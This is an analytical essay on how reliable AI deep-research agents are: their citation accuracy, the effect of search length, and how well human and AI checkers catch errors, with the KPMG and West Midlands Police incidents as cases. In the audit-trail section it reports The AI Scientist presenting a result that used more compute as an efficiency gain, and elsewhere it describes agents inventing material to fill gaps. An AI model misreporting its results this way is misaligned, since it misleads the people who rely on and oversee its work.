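After training, the share of answers to 512 test questions that passed every step rose from 4.9 to 9.8 per cent. Much of the improvement came from citations, as failures at the first step, which requires a relevant citation, fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that reached the conflict check, the model ignored a conflict in 39 per cent before training and 35 per cent afterwards. About 16 per cent of the answers that reached this check passed every step, both before and after training. The trained model may have faced harder cases, since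 nearly twice as many of its answers reached the check, but these results are weak evidence that it learned to handle conflicts.

### When the official source is wrong

The reward model's instructions rank sources by authority in a fixed order: official regulatory documents, independent research institutions, credible media, corporate communications and personal blogs. This order would have led to the right answer about the invented penalty, where a summary of the legislation contradicted what looked like a conspiracy blog.

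This approach could fail on one version of the *DRNoise* test, in which the researchers put the false answer in an official audit report. The records that contradicted the report included supplier memos and ledgers, which would probably count as corporate communications under the ranking. An agent could name both sides, choose the audit report because it was official, and pass the final step with a wrong answer.

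GPT-5.4 got 35 of the 100 questions right when the false answer came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, 12 when it came from the trade publication, and 12 when it came from the audit report. The model therefore gave some weight to the type of source, but the audit report's official label didn't lower its score further. A model trained to follow the fixed ranking might do worse, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. They say their method measures how well an answer uses its sources, not whether it is true, and that developers need a separate check for correctness. Such a check is easy to run on training questions with known answers, but not on a user's new question.

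NATO's two-part code handles this problem better because it rates the source and the claim separately. An auditor with an excellent record could get an A, while the auditor's claim gets a 5 if the delivery logs contradict it. The source's access to the facts also matters. A regulator's own page is excellent evidence of when the regulator closed a case. But a police statement about an arrest is one party's account, and a bystander's video on a personal blog may be better evidence of what happened.

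## Does a longer search reduce errors?

An agent that has found two conflicting accounts usually needs to search further, and GPT-5.4 often stopped too soon in the *DRNoise* test. But each extra step is another chance to misread a page or follow a bad lead, so a longer search could add errors as well as remove them.

### Fifty steps at 98 per cent each

Suppose a task has 50 necessary steps and an agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36 per cent. If the agent also catches and repairs 80 per cent of its errors, each step is right 99.6 per cent of the time, and the chance rises to 82 per cent. But the programming agents that checked their own work repaired only about half of the errors they found. If an agent caught 80 per cent of its errors and repaired half of those, the chance would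 be 55 per cent.

This argument supports checking, but it describes a search poorly, because an agent whose search fails can run another. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded the tool errors of MiroThinker-30B, an open-weight research model, in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. On GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants, 72 per cent of its steps had a tool error, such as typing a web address into a search tool instead of opening the page. Its runs averaged 42 steps, so it would have answered almost no questions correctly if every step had needed to succeed, but it got 63 per cent right. On BrowseComp, only a quarter of its steps had tool errors, but it got 17 per cent of the questions right.

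One error in a search often leads to others. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, describe an agent that had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players' breaks, the referee and the year the loser turned professional. The agent settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, before checking it against the clues. Several searches later, it used the year Zhao turned professional to confirm the clue about the loser, although Zhao had won. Annotators marked four of the run's eight segments as errors, but all four followed from the first choice of match.

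When errors cluster in this way, fewer runs contain one. With a 2 per cent error rate, if errors always occurred together, 98 per cent of runs would have none and the rest would be wrong from start to finish. Those runs would be hard to correct by searching longer, because the agent would use the extra searches to pursue the wrong match. HypoSearch compares rival leads to try to prevent this.

### More searching finds more answers

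The best models now answer about nine in ten of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions correctly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Measuring how much of such a score comes from searching requires testing the same model while changing only how much it may search. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, did this in its 2026 test *BrowseComp*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each limit on search turns.

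| Model and search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3 | 65.2 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 33.7 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 20.0 | 35.2 | 69.1 |

Every model improved greatly with a longer search. Claude Opus 5 was behind GPT-5.6 Sol with one turn but ahead of it with 25, so skill at long searches seems to be partly separate from skill at short ones. The longer search raised Opus 5's cost from 14 cents a question to 99.

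The number of questions varied between configurations, from 100 to 632 for the 25-turn results in the table, so small differences mean little. The models also read only excerpts from the search results, which probably lowered their scores. More importantly, a run that gives no answer scores zero, even though it wouldn't mislead a user. For example, one question asks for a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience and once had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes (Plastic Man). In a shallow run, the agent made two broad searches and ended without naming anyone. Opus 5 scored 35.8 per cent with one turn, but some of the other 64 per cent may have been blanks rather than false answers, and part of the later gain may come from filling them in.

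BrowseComp also uses questions selected because a single search would rarely answer them, so longer searches are certain to help somewhat. For a simpler question, such as when the polls close, searching for 25 turns may not help at all.

Developers can also use more computing time by running several agents at once. According to Anthropic's figures, which R&D World (2026) compiled in June, using a team of agents raised Claude Mythos 5's BrowseComp score from 88.0 to 93.3 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 84.3 to 88.5. Mythos 5's failures fell by more than two-fifths. The extra searching may not account for the whole gain, because a team may also divide the work better.

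The benefit eventually levels off. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the turn limit for an agent on BrowseComp-Plus, a later version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. Accuracy rose steadily to about 100 turns, then flattened.

How the agent uses its turns also matters. In Li and colleagues' runs, the agent answered correctly 62 per cent of the time when a page with the necessary evidence appeared in its search results, and 87 per cent when it opened such a page. Some of this difference may arise because the right page is easier to recognise on easier questions. Still, a fact-checker would expect an agent that opens the page to do better than one that reads the snippet and searches again.

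BrowseComp counts right answers, but people who use a report also care about false statements. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for the GPT-5 generation of 2025 on questions like those people ask ChatGPT. With browsing on, 4.5 per cent of the claims by GPT-5's thinking version were incorrect, compared with 9.6 per cent for the ordinary GPT-5, 12.7 for o3 and 12.9 for GPT-4o. All four models could browse, so these rates can't show how many errors browsing prevented. They do suggest that extra reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy, because o3 reasons at length before answering and its error rate was still close to that of GPT-4o, which doesn't.

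### Reasoning, searching and reading the fact-check

The study of claims checked by PolitiFact, which the Stanford Cyber Policy Center described, is more useful here because it compares similar models with and without each kind of help. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) scored the 15 models from 0 to 1 on how well they matched PolitiFact's verdicts, giving each of the six ratings equal weight. Models with neither search nor special reasoning scored between about 0.1 and 0.3.

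Reasoning added 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model did slightly worse with it. Web search added much more for OpenAI's models, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini. The two Gemini models that had search did worse with it than without it. One of them gave a link in only 14 of its roughly 6,000 answers, and the other never gave one.

Finally, DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles. This added a further 0.16 for GPT-4o with search, 0.24 for GPT-4o mini with search, and at least 0.6 for the two Gemini models. They conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. That conclusion is weak because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 98 per cent of the time the six summaries supplied included the right one.

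Web search may have helped in much the same way. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 per cent of its answers. As Full Fact's test suggested, relying on existing fact-checks won't help with a claim nobody has checked yet, however long the agent searches. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably use search better.

### Support falls as the search budget grows

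Onweller and colleagues provide the main evidence that long searches do harm. They tested two models with seven different limits on tool calls. The table shows citation support as a percentage.

| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

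At every limit, at least 92 per cent of the links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues therefore blame information overload. They think an agent that has to combine many passages still finds good pages but becomes more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. This is plausible, since Hirsch and colleagues found far more mistakes in one system's summaries of several pages than in another's summaries of single pages.

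The decline is uneven. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150.

The samples also seem to be small. Most of Claude's percentages are consistent with about 40 to 50 checks of a sentence against a page, and most of GPT-5.4's with about 100 to 140. Each percentage may therefore come from only a few reports, so one badly cited report could change it a lot. With 46 checks, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, even if every check is independent. Claude's fall from 74 per cent at 10 calls to 58 per cent at 150 could therefore be due to chance. GPT-5.4's fall is harder to explain by chance.

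Longer reports could explain part of the drop in scores. After two tool calls, an agent has little to write about and may put a link after nearly every sentence. After 150, it may add background, comparisons and conclusions, with one link at the end of a paragraph. The scoring method treats that link as the source for every unlinked sentence before it in the passage. Suppose a page supports the sentence next to its link 80 per cent of the time and the earlier sentences 20 per cent of the time. A report with a link after every sentence would score 80 per cent, while one with a link after every fourth sentence would score 35 per cent, even if the agent was just as good at choosing and reading pages.

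A fairer test would require reports to be the same length and have a link after every sentence, whatever the search limit. It would also check whether the unsupported sentences were false. The experiment is reasonable evidence that citations get worse as the search grows, but it doesn't reliably show how much worse.

### Failed runs are longer

Li and colleagues also recorded more than 97,000 runs in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, tried to answer about 6,000 difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of 15 million documents. It attempted each question 16 times. Runs that ended in a wrong answer averaged 71.7 tool calls, compared with 38.4 for successful runs. Extra searches accounted for four-fifths of the difference. Li and colleagues think the model searched inefficiently or in the wrong direction in the failed runs.

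But hard questions could cause both longer searches and more failures. Suppose half the questions are easy, with runs that take 25 calls and succeed 90 per cent of the time, and half are hard, with runs that take 80 calls and succeed 20 per cent of the time. Within each half, length has no effect on success. Successful runs would still average 35 calls and failed runs 74, close to the real figures, because most successes would be on easy questions and most failures on hard ones.

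The real questions varied widely in difficulty. More than a fifth were questions the model almost never answered correctly, and about 30 per cent were questions it nearly always answered correctly. The best comparison would be between successful and failed runs on the same question, which 16 attempts per question would make possible.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that missing tools can make runs both longer and less accurate. On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent that could only search made 71 calls on average and answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly. When it could also open pages and search them for exact words, it averaged 50 calls and answered 62 per cent correctly. The model and questions were the same, so the missing tools caused both the extra calls and the extra errors. Stopping the search-only agent after 50 calls would not have raised its accuracy to 62 per cent.

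Another result suggests that the failed runs were not conducted especially badly. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a smaller model on the successful runs and another on the failed ones. The two copies scored almost the same on BrowseComp-Plus, 54.8 and 55.1 per cent respectively. If failure came mainly from bad search habits, the second copy should have learned them and done worse.

Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and divided each into segments with one immediate aim, such as finding a source or comparing two candidates. They used language models to identify possible errors, and human experts made the final decisions. In failed runs, 17.4 per cent of segments contained errors, compared with 6.3 per cent in successful runs. At least one error occurred in 97.3 per cent of failed runs and 36.9 per cent of successful ones, so a correct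 answer doesn't prove that the investigation was sound.

Part of the gap follows from how errors and failures are defined. A run that ends in a wrong answer counts as failed, and presenting that answer will usually count as an error too. Runs in the part of the collection that became a benchmark average roughly 12 segments, and in a run of that length one such error adds 8 percentage points to the error rate. The experts could also see the correct answer while they worked, which may have made them more suspicious of runs that missed it. Hard questions could again explain both the errors and the failures.

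For deciding how long an agent should search, it is more useful to know where the errors occurred. Only 2.9 per cent of segments spent on retrieval contained errors, compared with 60.5 per cent of those in which the agent chose between candidates or committed to an answer. The annotators' rules widen this difference, because they didn't count a search as an error just because it found nothing. Even so, the difference is further evidence against treating all 50 steps as equally risky. Ten more searches may add little risk compared with one careless decision about their results, which can make the whole run fail.

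Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI auditors could find the errors after a run had finished. The auditor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall, finding on average 67 per cent of the erroneous segments in the easier runs and 41 per cent in the harder ones. Both figures are below the 80 per cent that raised the hypothetical 50-step run to 82 per cent. The auditor had only the record of the run to work from, and one that could do its own searches might do better.

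### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

An average also hides that agents fail in opposite ways. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the main faults in runs by MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini. On XBench-DS, a set of 100 search questions, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 runs and got 41 questions right, while MiroThinker stopped too early in one and got 73 right. A rule that made GPT-5-mini continue would probably have helped it.

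On BrowseComp, by contrast, poor queries were the most common fault for both models, affecting 47 of MiroThinker's 100 runs and 41 of GPT-5-mini's. In nine runs, MiroThinker also went down what Yu and colleagues call rabbit holes, long detours through barely relevant pages, and in twelve it overlooked evidence it had already found. An agent that keeps sending the same vague query needs a different query, or a prompt to reread what it has, rather than permission to search 50 more times.

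Long reports bring other problems. Yu and colleagues examined 100 reports from each of two research systems. In the first, which ran on GPT-5, the most common fault was drifting from the user's question or instructions as material accumulated. This affected 51 reports. In the second, which ran on Step-3.5-Flash, 80 reports contained material that the system had made up to fill gaps in its evidence. More searching could worsen the first system's drift by adding more to read, but it might fill some of the second system's gaps, provided the system detected them before it started writing.

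Because GPT-5 judged reports by a system that also ran on GPT-5, it may have missed some of that system's faults. This makes the comparison between the two systems less reliable than the finding that they failed in different ways.

### Better answers with worse citations

BrowseComp scores rise with more searching while citation support falls, and both results can be right. Suppose each search has an 8 per cent chance of finding the page that answers a question. Two searches will find it 15 per cent of the time, and 25 searches 88 per cent of the time. If the agent recognises the page when it opens it, the failed searches don't make the answer less accurate.

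A longer search can lower the share of a report's claims that its citations support, even if the original claims don't change. Suppose an agent writes 10 cited claims after two searches, and the cited pages support 8 of them. After 25 searches, it keeps those 10 and adds 50 on side issues, of which the cited pages support 27. Citation support falls from 80 per cent to 58, about as much as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. The report now has 35 supported claims instead of 8, and 25 unsupported claims instead of 2.

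The longer search is better for a reader who only wants the answer, because the answer may depend on just three of those 60 claims, but a reader who copies a sentence from the report into a briefing is more likely to pick a bad one. Onweller and colleagues suggest that agents might do better to cite selectively. A developer could go further by putting no limit on the search and having the agent write only the claims that the answer needs.

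## Can users catch the mistakes?

A reader who wants to copy one sentence into a briefing can check it against its source. Few people have time to do this for a whole report, so most will check some claims and trust the rest. How well this protects them depends on how many errors the report contains and whether they spot the error when they check a false claim.

### Checking ten claims in a hundred

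Suppose 10 per cent of the claims in a long report are wrong, and a reader checks ten at random without making any mistakes. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the reader would have to check 29 claims. If the report has 100 claims, ten random checks will on average find one of the ten errors and miss the other nine.

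Finding no errors in a few checks is only weak evidence that the claims are accurate. Even if 26 per cent of them were wrong, a user who checked ten at random would find no errors about one time in twenty.

Checking a random sample of claims is a reasonable way to decide whether to trust a report at all, but it may miss the few claims that a particular decision depends on. If a decision depends on three claims and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. A reader can deal with that risk by checking all three, but has to work out which three they are and can't rely on the agent to point out its weak claims, since agents often stay confident when they are wrong.

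### Specialists alone, and with a verifier

All of this assumes that the checker never makes a mistake, which *DeepFact* tested on specialists with PhD-level training in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Deep research systems wrote a report on each question, and each specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident checking. They then judged 40 claims per report, selected for being important or likely to be wrong.

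A quarter of the claims the specialists saw were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attributing a finding to the wrong paper. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Even so, they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly.

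The specialists would have scored higher by rejecting every claim without reading it. Of the 143 hidden claims in the main test set, 120 contained a planted error, so rejecting them all would have scored 84 per cent. The specialists must have missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors. They were working in their own fields, on reports they had chosen, with money at stake, though planted errors may be harder to spot than ordinary ones.

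The researchers then had the specialists review disputed verdicts, using a procedure called Audit-then-Score. The specialists' first verdicts became a provisional answer key. An automated verifier judged the same claims and had to submit evidence for its verdict wherever it disagreed with the key. A specialist compared the two arguments and changed the key only if the verifier's was stronger. The researchers scored the verifier against the key only after these corrections. They repeated the process with two stronger verifiers.

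| Round | Verifier the specialists reviewed | Hidden claims judged correctly (%) | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8 | 621 | 65.5 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4 | 361 | 21.1 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3 | 247 | 7.7 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9 | 182 | 5.7 |

In the first round, the gain came from the verifier correcting more of the specialists' mistakes than it introduced. The specialists had got 56 hidden claims wrong. The verifier was right about 40 of these, and the specialists accepted its correction on 32. Both were wrong about the other 16, so neither could correct the other and all 16 stayed wrong. The verifier was also wrong about 23 of the 87 claims the specialists had judged correctly, but they adopted its error on only four. Across all 143 claims, the verifier alone was right about 73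 per cent of the time, the specialists alone 61 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent.

Some of the improvement may have come from looking again, since the specialists knew the reports and the evidence better with each round. But the pattern of changes suggests that they weighed the arguments rather than deferring to the machine. Reviewing a challenge to a claim is easier than checking the claim alone, because the expert is given the possible error and the evidence for it and only has to judge whether they hold up. A company that relies on one specialist to read through an agent's report is therefore giving that person the harder job.

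DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4 per cent across all 621 claims in the test set. This score is not comparable with the specialists' 60.8 and 90.9 per cent, because most of the 621 claims were ordinary sentences rather than planted errors. The verifier had also supplied evidence for some of the answers in the key used to score it. About one in seven of the claims it marked as supported were not supported.

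How many mistakes users catch depends heavily on which verifier they use. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the researchers turned into a checker, recognised almost 99 per cent of the supported claims, but a third of all the claims it approved were unsupported. A user who asks a second research agent whether a report is accurate could easily get similarly unreliable approval.

Building the benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours, or at least 25 minutes per claim across all the rounds. At that rate, checking a report with 100 claims would take more than 40 hours. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim, so it could check the same report for $116. Checking related claims in groups of ten would reduce the cost to about $21, but grouping lowered its accuracy to 76.3 per cent. The cheapest sensible approach is probably to run the verifier on every claim and have a person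 review only the ones it flags, though that person would still miss any errors that the verifier and the agent shared.

### How readers use an AI check

Most people who read these reports aren't specialists and won't have an elaborate verifier. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against a spreadsheet of 1,724 films. A panel beside the article offered an automatic check, a chatbot, a searchable table and a tool for drawing charts. Of the six claims the researchers had written into the article, three were true, two were misleading, and one couldn't be settled with the data.

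Nine people usually started with the AI and then confirmed its answer by hand. Six started by hand and used the AI as a supplement, and four ran both at once. Participants drew a chart 55 times after the automatic check had finished, to see whether the check was right. This is close to what *DeepFact* recommends. Most participants said they wanted the AI to go first but to make the decision themselves.

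Their verdicts were not much better than the machine's, however:

| Type of claim | Verdicts | AI check correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Both were nearly perfect on true claims and close to chance on misleading ones. Most of the mistakes came from a single claim, that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. The article based this on dramas having the highest average rating in the spreadsheet, and anyone who looked up the rating would have found it correct. A link in a deep research report can mislead in the same way when the page supports the number but not the conclusion drawn from it.

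The participants recognised only about half of the misleading claims they checked. If readers do the same with the errors in a report that is 10 per cent wrong, ten random checks will reveal an error about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent if they recognised every error they checked. They may not realise they have missed any. When participants called a claim verified, their confidence averaged 6.6 out of 7, yet most of the misleading claims they missed were among those they called verified.

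The study is small, and because everyone had access to the AI tools, it can't show whether the tools helped or hurt. The participants came from university networks, were used to reading charts, and had the right dataset already loaded, yet they reached only about six verdicts in 24 minutes. A reader who has to find the right passage in a long web page may well be slower. The AI tools ran on GPT-4.1, and a current model would probably do better on the drama claim.

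A polished answer can also make readers less careful. Thinh and colleagues cite a review of research on AI-assisted decisions that warns of a "fluency trap", in which conversational systems make people feel they understand more without reliably improving their decisions. Explanations don't necessarily help either. Lim and Perrault, whom they also cite, tested five ways of explaining an AI's fact-check, and only one improved people's performance, marginally. Citations may also make readers less careful, as the bullying article's references did with several historians in the Stanford study.

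Some participants in the FYI study checked one AI tool against the other. Both tools used the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. One participant noticed that the two had calculated different correlations from the same data, which was a useful warning. Participants who found charts too difficult had to rely on AI tools they trusted less.

### KPMG's 45 citations

Organisations can still publish faulty citations, although adding a second reader should help. In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how companies around the world use AI to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (June 2026) found that only five of the 45 citations in the report's country-by-country examples were accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but got its title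 or other details wrong, and 12 were too vague to match to a source with confidence.

GPTZero then compared the 33 sources it could identify with the passages that cited them. Twelve supported the passage, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. The report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the release never mentioned AI. For the Dutch telecoms company KPN, it cited a page where "agents" meant human call-centre staff or similar employees. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its passage, so correcting the citation details alone would not have fixed the report.

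GPTZero sells a tool for finding invented citations, so it has a reason to emphasize such cases. But The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* says KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, the National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what it said about them. GPTZero infers that an AI research tool wrote the examples and that nobody checked them, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists both the system involved and how much of the work it did as unconfirmed.

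KPMG had a rule that covered this. In Going Concern's *KPMG redefines excellence in the age of AI*, a spokesperson says the firm expects its people to use "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". The most basic check, opening each source before publication and comparing it with the passage, should have caught the errors. One person could have done that for 45 citations in a day or two. A magazine fact-checker would also have called the companies, and at least four of them would have objected.

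The report's readers didn't catch its errors for about eight months. In that time, several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered the report, and ChatGPT and Gemini cited it. The endnotes gave no web addresses, so even a suspicious reader would have had to search for each source. GPTZero's expert couldn't settle on a source for 12 of the endnotes.

### A football match that never took place

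West Midlands Police had more formal safeguards. In October 2025 the force was advising Birmingham's safety advisory group, which considers the risks of large public events, on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. In its report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

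The chief constable told MPs in December that the mistake came from "social media scraping". In January, he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. But the chief inspector of constabulary's report, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), quotes an interviewee from the force who attributed the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable then confirmed this in writing. Evidence in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that officers hadn't initially told the chief constable about it.

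The invented match did not cause the ban on Maccabi's supporters, because the group had decided on it eight days earlier. But Copilot may still have had some influence. The Home Affairs Committee found that a letter the force sent on 10 October, before the decision, included questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure to validate such material. Cooke found that some of the information in the report of 24 October had never passed through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Checking a list of Maccabi's fixtures or calling West Ham would have been enough to catch the mistake.

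The advisory group was a second chance to catch the errors, but the MPs concluded that it didn't challenge the police enough. Its chair asked for evidence that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the group received a longer document with more false claims in reply. Much like someone reading a deep research report, the members had a confident, detailed text and couldn't see where each statement came from.

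Copilot's answer was a quick search result rather than a deep research report, and neither case shows how often review fails. Both show that a review procedure can't catch mistakes in text that skips it. AI makes skipping review easier because it can produce a finished paragraph at the stage where a researcher would once have had notes that obviously needed checking.

### Recording the evidence for each claim

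One proposed remedy is to make the agent hand over its evidence with the report. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a research agent should keep an audit trail for every claim. The trail is a network of three kinds of record:

- A source record contains the page's address, the passage the agent used and the time it was retrieved.
- A reasoning record contains an inference, its type, such as a deduction or a synthesis of several passages, and the model that made it.
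- A claim record contains the statement and its place in the report.

Labelled links connect the records. A link might mark a passage as supporting a claim, with a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly, or as contradicting it. A reader could start from any sentence and follow the links back to the passages it is based on.

A log of actions lists the searches the agent ran and the pages it opened, in order. A reader can learn from it that the agent opened the KPN page, but not which sentence of the report depends on that page or how the agent settled a disagreement. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It was asked to reduce the computing resources needed to train a model without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used more computing resources, and its paper still presented this as improved efficiency. The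 logs recorded what had run, but independent evaluators spent hours working out how the results had led to that conclusion.

The proposal includes four measures of how auditable a report is. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Provenance soundness is much the same as citation support. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

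Audit effort is the most useful of the four because it directly measures how much work the reader has to do to check the report. Transparency will be the hardest to calculate, since someone has to find all eight conflicts to know that the report left out six. A language model would produce the support scores, and it will sometimes be wrong. The agent might also write a plausible reasoning record after the fact, just as some agents look for a citation after they finish the sentence. The source records are safer, as long as ordinary software saves each passage when the agent retrieves it.

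Rasheed and colleagues haven't tried the system on users or measured its cost. They argue that automated checks on such a network would take milliseconds per claim, and that a short delay is preferable to finding a false conclusion later. Saving a passage for each claim should cost very little, but establishing whether the claim is true is expensive. *DeepFact*'s $1.16 a claim is a better guide to the cost of that work, which a trail doesn't replace. For example, even a perfect trail for Brownsville's 850 employees would have led to the company's own website.

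A February 2026 paper reported that research agents kept no record that would let a reader trace how the evidence led to each claim. The links in a deep research report provide only part of such a record. They usually lead to a page rather than a passage, and they don't show which sources disagree.

An evidence trail would have quickly exposed KPMG's worst examples, because a reviewer would have seen the passage about human agents next to the claim about AI agents. It might not have helped the police, because an officer who copies a sentence from Copilot into a report leaves out the evidence for it unless the force requires officers to include it.

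### Auditing an agent and auditing a reporter

Professionals also don't show readers most of their work. A newspaper article rarely includes the reporter's notes, and some of its sources may be anonymous. An agent's claims are usually easier to check one by one, because an outsider can open the agent's links but can't listen to a reporter's phone calls.

Readers of an article seldom have to check it themselves because an editor is supposed to have done some of the checking. The editor can ask to see the notes, knows which reporters are careful, and can ask why a paragraph is vague. Readers of an agent's report often have to do the editor's job too, and the report may contain more than a hundred links. Checking 113 links at two minutes each would take nearly four hours. Readers can ask the agent to explain itself, but they may get only another fluent answer that also needs checking.

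A fair comparison would therefore be between the reader of an agent's report and a newspaper editor, who has more access, more practice and usually a shorter text to check. If a newsroom or company gives someone an editor's role, along with the agent's saved sources and a verifier's objections, the agent's work could be easier to audit than a reporter's, because software can keep every page the agent opened, whereas people lose or discard their notes.

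The West Midlands report contained errors of both kinds. Besides the invented match, it stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed Maccabi's game in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200, and had mentioned the figure of 5,000 for a different match, in Paris. The figure in the force's own records of the briefing was about 2,000. Anyone with a fixture list could have disproved the match. But the inspectors couldn't establish what the Dutch police had said in the video meeting, because nobody recorded it and the officer who attended had disposed of his handwritten notes.
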